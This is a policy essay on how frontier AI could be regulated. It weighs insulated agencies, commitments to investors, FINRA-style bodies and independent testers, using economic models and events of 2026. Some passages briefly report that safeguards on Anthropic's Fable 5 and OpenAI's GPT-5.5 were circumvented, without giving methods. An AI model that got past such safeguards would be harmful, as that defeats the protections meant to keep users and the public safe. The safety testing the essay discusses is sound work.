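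Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas propose a new cabinet-level department in a bill they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The department would enforce a ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also monitor other frontier models, and a board of experts would advise it. Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". A House bill from June, which AIP's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists with no co-sponsors, would also set up a department.

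A cabinet secretary answers to voters only indirectly, through the president. Voters choose the president on dozens of issues at once, and a second-term president can't run again, although Alesina and Tabellini assume that he still tries to help his party win.

Supporters of insulation usually reply that voters' attention comes and goes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election rushed out AI proposals in the weeks before the bill appeared. Elections are supposed to prompt this kind of response, but the rush followed a summer of alarming incidents. Companies lobby even in quiet years, and small exemptions that never become an election issue can weaken a rule.

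One remedy is to elect the regulator separately, so that people vote on a single subject. Maskin and Tirole cite a finding by the economists Besley and Coate that consumers pay less for electricity in American states that elect their utility regulators. This is evidence that elections can discipline a regulator even when its work isn't getting national attention. However, voters have nothing like an electricity bill to show them regularly how much risk an AI regulator has accepted on their behalf.

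An insulated body might instead help voters enforce the promise. Stephenson (2004), in *Court of Public Opinion*, modelled a government that could ignore its courts but had to face voters who knew less than it did. In his model, voters force the government to respect a court's veto when the court's opposition to a law is more reliable information than the government's support for it. A commission that publicly refused to approve an AI model could work in the same way. But the commission would have to speak up while voters could still act, and they would have to trust it more than the government.

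### A mandate that goes stale

Suppose that in 2023 Congress had created an insulated agency whose only job was to test AI models before their public release. By the summer of 2026, that job would have been too narrow. The signatories of the September letter complain that companies have not been open about losing control of models they had not yet released, and they want examinations before companies use models internally as well as before release. The agency would have had no authority to examine models before internal use.

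Congress could amend the law, but the filibuster that protects the agency would also make its mistakes harder to correct. A company that liked the old mandate could block a change with the support of 41 senators. A cabinet secretary with wider powers could change policy in weeks, and the president could replace her if she refused.

Giving the agency a broad mandate would avoid this, but it would take away much of what made delegation attractive. Performance is harder to measure against a broad mandate. Maskin and Tirole also argue that unaccountable officials should have less discretion than elected ones. When an elected official uses her discretion badly, voters learn something about her and can act on it at the next election. They may learn as much about a judge who does the same, but they can't remove her.

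Supporters of insulation reply that Congress, which has yet to pass any frontier safety bill, is slow to correct mistakes. An agency that can write its own rules would probably revise them sooner. Politicians could also keep control of the goal and delegate only the means. In Britain, as Alesina and Tabellini note, the government chooses the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to reach it. For AI, Congress would decide how much risk is acceptable and an agency would decide whether a model stays within that limit. This division works well only if someone can measure the risk, so the lack of a good measure is a problem here too.

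The Sanders and Casar bill would generally cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and the secretary would adjust that threshold every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Annual adjustments are useful when training methods change, but they could also make the rules easy to relax. A secretary could exempt many models without a vote in Congress by raising the threshold far enough. Even the permanent ban would depend on whether the department judged that a system met the definition.

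The bill would also halt work on the covered models until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. A president who disliked the law and wanted AI companies to move fast could not weaken it by leaving posts empty, because that would prolong the pause. He could quickly appoint people who would write lenient rules, but voters would then have to judge him on the result.

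The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would bring AI oversight back to Congress at fixed intervals. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the energy secretary would have to propose a permanent oversight system within 360 days and update the plan at least once a year, and the Energy Department's testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. That would give elected politicians a regular chance to correct mistakes. It would also let the industry prepare for the expiry date, when 41 senators could be enough to block renewal.

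## The case for committing to investors, including to light rules

Supporters of insulation and of elected control both want to protect the public from AI developers, but many independent regulators were created to protect companies from governments. When European countries privatized their telephone and electricity companies, they had to persuade buyers that ministers would not change the terms after the sale. AI developers now want similar reassurance, and some opponents of regulation want the state to promise that the rules will stay light.

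### The price cut

Suppose a state wants a private investor to build a power plant. The plant costs 100 to build and 4 a year to run, and the state promises that the owner may charge 12 a year for its output, leaving 8 a year after running costs. Once the plant is built, the state cuts the price to 5. The owner still makes 1 a year by running the plant and nothing by closing it, so the owner keeps it running and customers save 7 a year.

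An investor who foresees the cut does not build, and even a modest risk of it can deter him. If the plant lasts 25 years and he could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, the promised 8 a year is worth about 113 today, while 1 a year is worth about 14. A 13 percent chance that the state will cut the price as soon as the plant opens makes the plant a bad investment.

Economists call this hold-up, which means worsening the terms for an investor who has already spent the money and cannot withdraw it. As on the flood plain, people act on their expectations and the government then prefers to break its promise. The settlers gained from the broken promise, but the investor loses. Customers benefit at first, but once investors learn to expect this, they stop building plants.

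In *The Institutions of Regulation*, Spiller and Tommasi (2004) explain why utilities are more exposed to this than other businesses. An electricity company's cables and trenches are worth little anywhere else, so the owner cannot leave. Laying two sets of wires in one street rarely makes economic sense, so a few firms supply everyone and the public suspects them of abusing a monopoly. Nearly every voter also pays the bill. A steel mill is just as hard to move, but few people pay attention to the price of steel, so politicians gain little by squeezing the mill's owner.

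Borrowing the money does not help. If the price cut bankrupts the company, the lenders take over the plant, face the same choice as the old owner and keep it running.

A government can do all this without seizing anything. In early 1999 a company called Azurix paid almost $440 million to run water services in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires. Azurix said the provincial government then blocked tariff adjustments and failed to make investments it had promised. Within about two years Azurix decided to give up the concession and seek international arbitration.

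Spiller and Tommasi expect the temptation to be greatest when politicians think only of the next election, courts and other institutions are weak, and the industry needs little new investment or technology. In that last case, the government loses little by scaring investors away. Companies that fear hold-up may still invest, but they choose projects that pay back quickly, spend as little as possible on maintenance and charge high prices at the start.

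### Telephone companies in five countries

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. For each country, they asked how much freedom political institutions, regulatory procedures and economic conditions left the government to expropriate the company through administrative decisions, and how well the sector performed. They found that many kinds of procedure could work as long as something stopped officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, companies did not make long-term investments. Some countries could restrain officials only through inflexible rules, and in others public ownership might be the only feasible choice.

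Telecoms investment jumped in Britain even though the country has no constitutional protection against a regulator's discretion and had little experience of regulating private utilities. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, found that Britain's commitment to investors rested on the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, which mattered because operating licences fixed the rules for prices. Several weaker safeguards also helped.

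Jamaica relied on a rigid licence that gave the telephone company a long monopoly and a high assured rate of return, and left the regulator almost no discretion. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defended this as a pragmatic second-best for a country with Jamaica's institutions, and found that telephone service had improved a lot. But Spiller had warned in 1992, in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, that such generous terms might tempt a future government to renegotiate.

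That is roughly what happened. In September 1999 the government and the company agreed to dismantle the monopoly, according to Brown's *Telecommunications liberalization in Jamaica* (2002). A new law then replaced the assured return with a price cap from March 2001, according to the Office of Utilities Regulation's *Cable & Wireless Jamaica's Price Cap Plan* (2001). This was not a plain case of hold-up, because the company had agreed to end its monopoly, but the promise did not last in its original form.

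Argentina sold its telephone network before it had built a proper regulatory structure, and the government kept wide discretion. Spiller was not surprised that only three outside investors wanted to take over the companies.

These cases can't prove that restraint on officials caused the investment, because the five countries differ in many other ways. But they do cast doubt on the assumption that independence is enough. Spiller warned that a "runaway agency" could bankrupt a company even against the government's wishes, so an independent regulator with a vague mandate gives investors little protection. He wanted limits on the regulator's discretion as well. In arguing for insulating AI rules, Callander calls for nearly the opposite, an agency with broad powers it can use to write stricter rules later. A developer could reasonably fear that agency more than it fears a minister.

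### Where governments grant independence

If governments create independent regulators to make their promises believable, regulators should be most independent where investors most need to believe those promises. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, tested this on 33 regulators in seven West European countries. He scored each regulator's independence from 0 to 1 by averaging 21 legal features in five equally weighted groups. The features included how long the head's term lasted, the grounds for dismissal, who controlled the budget and whether the government could overturn the regulator's decisions. Fields that a ministry regulated directly scored 0.

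His scores give these averages for each field:

| Field | Regulators scored | Average legal independence |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 7 | 0.60 |
| Electricity | 7 | 0.55 |
| Financial markets | 7 | 0.55 |
| Medicines | 5 | 0.32 |
| Food safety | 7 | 0.24 |

Gilardi then used regressions to see what explained the differences. Regulators had more independence in markets that governments had recently opened to competition, but the broader distinction between economic and social regulation explained more of the variation. Regulators had less independence in countries with more "veto players" (parties or institutions that can block policy changes). He suggested that governments there need delegation less because their policies are already hard to reverse. A country's openness to trade and foreign investment made no difference, although the theory had predicted it would.

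One of his results supports his argument less than he claims. He expected economic regulation to make less difference in countries with many veto players, and he reads the combined effect of the two as confirming this. But the coefficient he reports is positive, which means economic regulation made more difference in those countries. Studies of central banks had mostly argued that veto players encourage delegation, because they make it hard to take independence away again. Gilardi (2007) compared central banks with regulatory agencies and found a puzzle that he thought cast doubt on the existing explanations.

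Even Gilardi's best model explains slightly less than half of the variation, and the scores measure a regulator's independence in law, which may differ from its independence in practice. Gilardi (2005) extended the test to 17 countries and seven sectors and found support for a further motive, that a government expecting to lose power may delegate so that its successors can't undo its policies. The library summary of his 2008 book, *Delegation in the regulatory state*, lists both credibility and tying the hands of future ministers as motives.

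The low scores for food and medicines regulators matter most for AI, since an AI safety regulator would resemble them more than it would a telecoms regulator. Governments sometimes protected safety agencies well (Sweden's and Britain's medicines regulators scored about 0.7), but Germany, Italy and the Netherlands left food safety to ministries. The European record is therefore a better precedent for insulating AI rules to reassure developers than to keep them strict.

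### The federal interventions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the method exposed only minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

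The government used export controls in what the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model. Lawyers still dispute whether existing law allows this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that no rule required them to (S&P Global, 2026).

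The department eased the order for selected companies and agencies in late June and lifted it on 30 June. Neither side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government made a similar request of OpenAI that month, and the company first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

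Anthropic had already spent the money to train its models when the terms changed, so the episode partly resembles hold-up. A trained model is worth little if its owner is not allowed to sell access to it. If a model leads the market for six months, losing 19 days means losing about a tenth of its best earning period.

The parallel with a power plant is weaker in other respects. Chips and data centres can serve other customers, and customers did not get cheaper service when the government blocked the models. The government said it acted on a security concern, so it may have changed its mind on new information. Developers also need to keep investing in new models. This is one of the conditions under which Spiller and Tommasi expect a government to behave better, because scaring investors off would soon hurt the government. The administration's quick reversal fits their view, though it may also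 have been satisfied with the fixes.

Within weeks officials were working on a more permanent answer. In July Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan after Silicon Valley leaders complained that federal action was ad hoc. The plan would give developers more certainty, and give both them and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting the standards.

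This serves the same purpose as a utility regulator, with the promise made to the industry. Officials also sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, which contributed to a fall in AI-related shares. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models. A regulator created under those pressures could give developers clearer and weaker rules, and the Bloomberg report does not specify what tests it would require.

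### Attempts to lock in light rules

Some politicians have tried to promise developers light rules as well as clear ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The moratorium's supporters had an argument similar to the one about hold-up. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a different one for each state, so the strictest state may set the rules for all of them. If each of the 50 states had an independent 1 percent chance each year of passing a law that developers could not live with, the chance that at least one would do so in any given year would be about 40 percent. A federal law that displaces state laws (preemption) removes that risk. But the moratorium would have displaced state rules without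 replacing them with federal safety rules.

Later attempts to preempt state AI laws also had little success. Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law himself. California's law on frontier models took effect the following month.

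The executive order of 2 June 2026 made a different kind of promise by stating that it authorised no mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreigners needed a licence to use its newest models. The department relied on export law, so it did not strictly contradict the order, but developers who had read the order as a promise of light regulation learned that it offered them little protection.

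Light rules now depend heavily on who holds office, and a statute would make them firmer. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed regulation and the president to resist it, and sees a chance for a compromise on light rules. Supporters of such a law have the second motive that Gilardi describes, since the president's veto protects them only until January 2029. After that, the filibuster would protect their statute as it would protect an insulated regulator.

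### Predictable rules and light rules

Developers who ask for certainty may prefer strict, predictable rules to lax, unpredictable ones. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and will bring in 150 if released. Under a strict but predictable system, the developer must spend another 20 on testing and safeguards and may then release the model, for a profit of 30. Under a system with no formal requirements, there is a 40 percent chance that an official will block the finished model. The developer's expected profit is then 0.6 × 150 − 100 = −10, so it would not train the model and would prefer the strict system.

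Anthropic's complaint in June was partly of this kind. Only days earlier, it had called for government power to block models that pose catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*. Anthropic objected to the lack of evidence and to the standard, which it said would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it across the industry, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. A government could have answered much of this by publishing its criteria, giving written reasons and setting a deadline for its decision, and still have blocked the model.

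OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the June executive order, combines promises about procedure with promises about outcomes. Its plan would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would also require annual independent audits and protect whistleblowers. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a model, and federal law would displace state laws on the same risks.

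OpenAI also wants a statutory deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if CAISI had not finished its evaluation. A president who disliked testing could then easily weaken the safety rule by leaving CAISI short of staff, letting models reach the public untested. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a shortage of staff would instead prolong the halt on new models. Congress could reassure developers without choosing either default, for example by letting them ask a court to order a decision when the agency is late.

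The economics of commitment points to a further weakness in promises of light rules, since a government may gain by breaking them after an accident. Suppose that light rules are worth 20 to society while models seem safe. An accident then shows that keeping them would cause expected harm of 50, while the government would lose 10 in trust and damages by breaking the promise. The government would tighten the rules, and developers can predict this. The promise therefore fails when they would most want to rely on it. As with the assurance to the Jamaican telephone company, the more one-sided the terms are, the more a later government gains by reopening them. The events of June 2026 suggest that even an accident may not be necessary, because a reported gap in one model's safeguards was enough to make an administration that preferred light rules intervene.

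Supporters of a light-touch statute can correctly reply that Congress would find it much harder to change course than the Commerce Department did. But if the statute stayed in place after a serious accident, the public would suffer the consequences, and preemption would prevent the states from stepping in. Protecting a strict rule from hasty repeal can also do harm, as the Mythos 5 exception showed, but the losses from delaying a useful model are usually easier to reverse than those from a catastrophe.

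Predictability also gives some companies a reason to defend strict rules. A developer that has hired safety staff and built testing systems to comply with a law loses part of that investment if the government drops the requirement and cheaper rivals enter the market. European firms that had spent money on complying with the AI Act were in a similar position when the EU postponed some of the Act's requirements.

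## The case for insulating the facts and leaving the decisions political

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that presidents may dismiss the leaders of independent agencies without cause (Mukunda, 2026, *AI has no future without credible regulation*). The ruling removed the main legal tool for protecting an AI commission and strengthened the case for the fourth position, that the law should protect only the testing of models.

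Freedman made the case the same week in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private testing of AI, and he thinks the independence of federal agencies was always partly an illusion, because commissioners faced consequences for defying a president even when he could not fire them. He divides AI governance into two jobs. He would move the first, measuring what a model can do and how dangerous it is, as far from politics as possible. He would leave the second, deciding how safe is safe enough and what happens to a model that falls short, to elected and accountable institutions.

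### Testers who compete

Freedman would build on CAISI, which would run tests, set measurement standards and publish its findings, but would have no power to act on them. Congress or an agency would set the risk thresholds. Private testers, which he calls independent verification organisations, would do much of the work, checking models against those thresholds and reporting to CAISI. Testers that were good at finding dangers and affordable fixes would keep getting work, and any that lost their independence would lose their accreditation.

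The federal government, the states and the public would then all have the same findings. A president could decline to act on a bad result, but a state could still act if Congress allowed it.

Freedman does not specify who would pay or accredit the testers. Developers are the obvious source of money, which would give testers a reason to please them. CAISI is the obvious accreditor, but its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, so a government could withdraw accreditation from a tester that kept embarrassing it. Freedman expects testers to survive changes of government because they will have earned credibility. New testers would not have earned it yet, so the system would be weakest in its first years.

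Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wrote to the Senate's leaders in September, wants the government to do more. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no healthy market in private testing exists, so the government should do the testing at first and gradually hand it over. After that, the government would still approve the testers and keep the power to act when testers failed. ARI also wants to keep the consequences of failing a test out of reach of "political whims", which is closer to the case for an insulated regulator than to Freedman's.

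### The accounting model

The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis starts from the same ruling in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He points out that nearly every proposed regulator would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire. He thinks AI companies already have much of the necessary machinery, such as published safety frameworks and tests by outsiders before release, but lack a common written standard and a body of auditors to verify that each company has met it.

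He takes the design from accounting. In 1973 the profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for 25 years it ran like a club. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

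A president could not rewrite such a standard, and could at most help block an appointment. But accounting standards have force because governments require companies to follow them, and each government can drop the requirement. So the design protects the content of the rules better than it protects the duty to obey them.

Freedman's testers would measure how dangerous a model is, while Gadinis's auditors would check whether a company had done what the standard requires. A company could pass a Gadinis audit and still release a dangerous model, unless the standard limited how dangerous a model could be. But auditing procedures requires less agreement about how to measure risk.

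### A FINRA for AI

The plan that Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop in July goes beyond fact-finding. It would create a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA, meaning a private body that governs its own industry under a federal agency's supervision.

Brokers have to belong to FINRA, and they fund it. FINRA writes rules that legally bind brokers, examines the brokers and punishes violations. The SEC approves the rules and can change them, and a broker who loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 because self-regulation had left gaps.

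Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, worked out what an AI version would need.

| | FINRA | Thomas's body for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokers | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations; foreign firms would follow the rules but have no vote |
| Money | The brokers | A levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to customers |
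| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Independent governors, outnumbering those from industry by two or three |
| Rules | The SEC approves them and can add to or delete them | A supervisor built from part of CAISI approves them, and can write its own if the body fails to act by a deadline |
| Enforcement | FINRA examines and disciplines; appeals go to the SEC, then the courts | The body's staff test models, including those that only the developer uses; the supervisor handles major violations |

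Thomas accepts that the president will control the supervisor, whichever agency takes the job. The private board would provide the insulation. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board, not the president, could remove them. A new member would need support from a majority of the industry members and a majority of the independent members, though the supervisor could veto the choice.

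The supervisor is also the weak point. American constitutional law does not allow a private body's rules to take effect without government approval, and some courts have indicated that the government must be able to edit them too. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor could act and make it consult the public, give reasons and defend its changes in court. These limits would probably protect existing rules better than new ones. The appointee of a president who wanted lax rules would have to justify deleting a strict rule, but could be slow to approve new ones. Since AI rules need frequent updating, such delays would matter within a year or two.

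Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body on 14 July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States.

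The Council's article calls a FINRA-style body a reasonable idea but identifies several unsolved problems, including how to fund it. Credit-rating agencies took fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The article therefore recommends that AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining what counts as safe. Thomas's levy only partly meets this objection, because Google and Amazon sell computing power and also build models.

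The other problems affect Freedman's plan as much as Hassabis's. Developers now decide which outsiders may test a model, release by release and under non-disclosure agreements, so a tester sees only what the company allows. Results also go out of date when a company changes a model. There is no settled science for measuring the risks, so politicians who dislike a finding will often have an expert to quote against it. Testers may also have to keep the most alarming findings secret, because some could help an attacker or a foreign government.

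### Auditors by 31 December

The White House accord of September 2026 contains a modest version of the same idea. Each of the six companies agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

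The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's Super Intelligence Force to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance.

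An auditor who starts work in December may therefore have no finished standard to audit against until a month later, and the company will have written that standard itself. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also has no clear penalties and no date for completing an audit, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

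The deadlines are voluntary, like the accord itself, which Trump has called "morally binding". The auditors will report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments provides for publishing what they find. Freedman's argument depends on other people being able to act on a result when the government won't, and without publication the accord doesn't make that possible.

The administration may add firmer duties. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due around the start of February.

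### The price of ignoring a bad result

The fact-finding plans can make it more embarrassing for a government to approve a model that failed its tests, but none of them can prevent it. Suppose a government gains 10 from letting a failed model through, because the industry is grateful and the country keeps its lead, but would lose 30 if the decision became an election issue. If the result is secret and has a one in five chance of leaking, the expected loss is 6 and the government approves the model. If the tester publishes the result and there is an even chance that voters care, the expected loss is 15 and the government blocks the model.

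Now suppose a Chinese company releases a stronger model, which raises the gain from approval to 20. The government then approves the failed model in full view of the public. Publication can outweigh an ordinary temptation to approve a failed model, but it has less effect when race pressure is high, which is when strict rules are most at risk. It also has less effect on a president who cannot run again.

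Governments have tried this arrangement in budget policy, where they are often tempted to spend more than they promised. Many countries have a fiscal council, a public body that publishes forecasts or judges whether the budget follows the government's own rules, but cannot change the budget. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often. Part of the difference may be selection, since governments that already want discipline are more likely to create a council. Earlier work by Debrun and Kinda at the International Monetary Fund suggested that effective councils are independent of politics and prominent in public debate.

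Fiscal councils also have the support of bond investors, and AI testers have no equivalent. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from its fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Investors, who could lose money if the figures were dishonest, sold government bonds. The finance minister lost his job within three weeks, and the government reversed most of the cuts. An AI developer's shareholders, by contrast, might well be pleased if a government waived a safety rule for one of its models.

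The UK's Climate Change Committee is a closer comparison, because it too warns about harms that may come long after today's politicians have left office. It recommends a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, and a government that chooses a different limit must publish its reasons. Governments followed its advice on the first six limits. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) found that members of Parliament treated the committee as a trusted source of information, in *The Influence of Climate Change Advisory Bodies on Political Debates*.

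The committee has had less success with the policies needed to meet those limits. In 2023 the government postponed a ban on new petrol cars from 2030 to 2035 despite the committee's criticism, though the next government restored the earlier date. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emissions cuts needed by 2030. Governments accepted its advice on limits many years away, but often balked at imposing the costs of meeting them. This resembles the promise not to build levees, which is easy to make before the flood.

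A government can also avoid embarrassment by stopping the reports. In late 2010 Hungary's government took away its fiscal council's staff and budget after the council criticised the government's plans. Something similar may already have happened to AI testing. According to Tech Policy Press, news broke days after Trump's June executive order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The order also placed important judgements about powerful models in a classified process. Semafor reported that when the government finished its framework for voluntary model reviews in August, the White House would not say whether it would release the framework.

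Fact-finders therefore need some of the same protections as regulators, above all a secure budget and the right to publish without permission. CAISI has neither, and after the June ruling Congress can probably do little to protect its director from dismissal. Private and foreign testers are harder for an American president to silence. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a method that defeated its safeguards across the board, and published the result. But the institute could do this only because OpenAI gave it access to the model.

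Congress could make a bad result harder to ignore. It could require the Commerce Secretary to explain in writing, within a fixed time, why a failed model should go on sale, as British ministers must explain a departure from the climate committee's advice. It could go further and bar cloud companies from hosting a failed model unless the secretary signed a public waiver. The government could then no longer relax the rule by doing nothing. But a tester's verdict would decide whether a product worth billions could be sold, which would give developers and ministers much more reason to pressure the tester.

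## Is relaxing an AI safety rule really time inconsistency?

Each of the four positions depends on a view of why governments relax safety rules. The credible commitment argument applies only if the government sincerely wanted the strict rule when it announced it and later finds that waiving it is the better choice. A small game with invented numbers shows when that happens.

### The blocking game

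Suppose a state announces that it will block unsafe AI models. A developer then decides whether to make its next model safe, and submits the finished model for approval. Releasing the model is worth 10 to society, of which the developer keeps 8. An unsafe model causes expected harm of 6, and making it safe costs the developer 2.

If the developer believes the threat, it pays the 2 and society gets 10 − 2 = 8. If it doesn't, the state faces an unsafe model. Blocking it would give society 0, while allowing it gives 10 − 6 = 4, so the state allows it. The developer foresees this and never pays, so society ends up with 4 instead of 8.

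If the harm is 12 instead of 6, allowing an unsafe model would give society −2, so the state would block it. The developer knows this and pays for safety, so the state doesn't need an independent agency. If the harm stays at 6 but safety costs 7, a safe model is worth 3 to society and an unsafe one 4. Relaxing the rule is then the right decision, and a state that had committed itself to the rule would be worse off.

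Time inconsistency arises only when the harm lies between the cost of safety and the value of release, here between 2 and 10. This is a problem for supporters of insulation, because the worst dangers fall outside that range. A state that believed a model would probably help someone start a pandemic would have no trouble blocking it. The theory applies to models that are very useful and moderately dangerous, or whose dangers are uncertain enough for a minister to make a moderate estimate of the harm.

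The game also assumes that the developer cannot repair a model after the state blocks it. If the developer could add the missing safeguards late at a cost of 3, the state would get 7 by holding the model back until it did. That is more than 4, so the threat to delay would be believable. Developers can often add filters against misuse to a finished model, but a flaw that comes from training may cost far more to remove. The commitment problem is therefore worst for flaws that cost little to prevent and a lot to fix.

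Repetition also helps the state. It loses 4 by blocking one unsafe model, but if that convinces developers to make later models safe, it gains 4 on each of them and recovers its loss with the next release. Frontier developers release models far more often than rivers flood, so a government could build a reputation quickly, provided that developers can see how strictly it tests and that it expects to be in office for the next few releases.

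For the argument to hold, developers must also act on the policy they expect, as the settlers on the flood plain do, and there is a little evidence that they do. Anthropic (2026) says its safety policy pushed it to build better classifiers, filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, because staff had to treat them as a requirement for launch. This is a company's account of a rule it imposed on itself, but it describes the kind of response the theory requires.

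### An independent body with ordinary priorities

Suppose the state gives the decision to a commissioner whom no minister can dismiss, and tells her to do what is best for society. When the unsafe model arrives, she compares 4 with 0 and allows it, as the minister would have done. Her protection from dismissal makes no difference, because she would allow the model without any political pressure.

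She will hold firm only if she counts harm more heavily than society does. If she multiplies it by k, her net gain from relaxing the rule is 10 − 6k, which is negative once k is above 10/6, or about 1.67. She is then the AI version of Rogoff's central banker. The weight she needs depends on the model. If the harm were 9, she would need a weight above 1.11, and if it were 3, above 3.33.

Her caution makes society worse off when safety is expensive. If the harm is 6 and safety costs 7, she still blocks the unsafe model, so the developer pays for safety and society gets 3 instead of 4. If safety costs 9, which is more than the developer earns from a release, the developer never releases the model and society loses the whole 4.

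A government can write a stricter standard into a commissioner's mandate instead of finding a commissioner who already holds one. A law might tell the agency to approve a model only if its benefits are at least twice its expected harm. A model with benefits of 10 and harm of 6 would then fail, whatever the commissioner privately thinks. If the law instead told her to balance safety against innovation and national competitiveness, she would weigh the model as the minister does. Two agencies with identical terms, budgets and protection from dismissal could make opposite decisions on the same model because their mandates differ. The mandate matters as much as the insulation, so bills that specify only the insulation leave half the problem unsolved.

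### New evidence

Governments can have good reasons to loosen a rule, and the best one is that the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. If tests showed that the harm in the blocking game was 1 instead of 6, spending 2 to prevent it would be a waste.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast a society should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. The best policy is therefore to start cautiously and let more industries adopt the technology over time.

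In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. When the possible damage is large, faster progress justifies waiting longer, because the damage grows with the technology's power and the loss from a short delay is small compared with the gains to come.

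A government that followed this path would relax its rules repeatedly without breaking a promise, and it could announce the schedule in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a version in which the state keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. They don't support relaxing a rule just because AI is improving quickly. However, their model economy has no foreign rivals, and they warn readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

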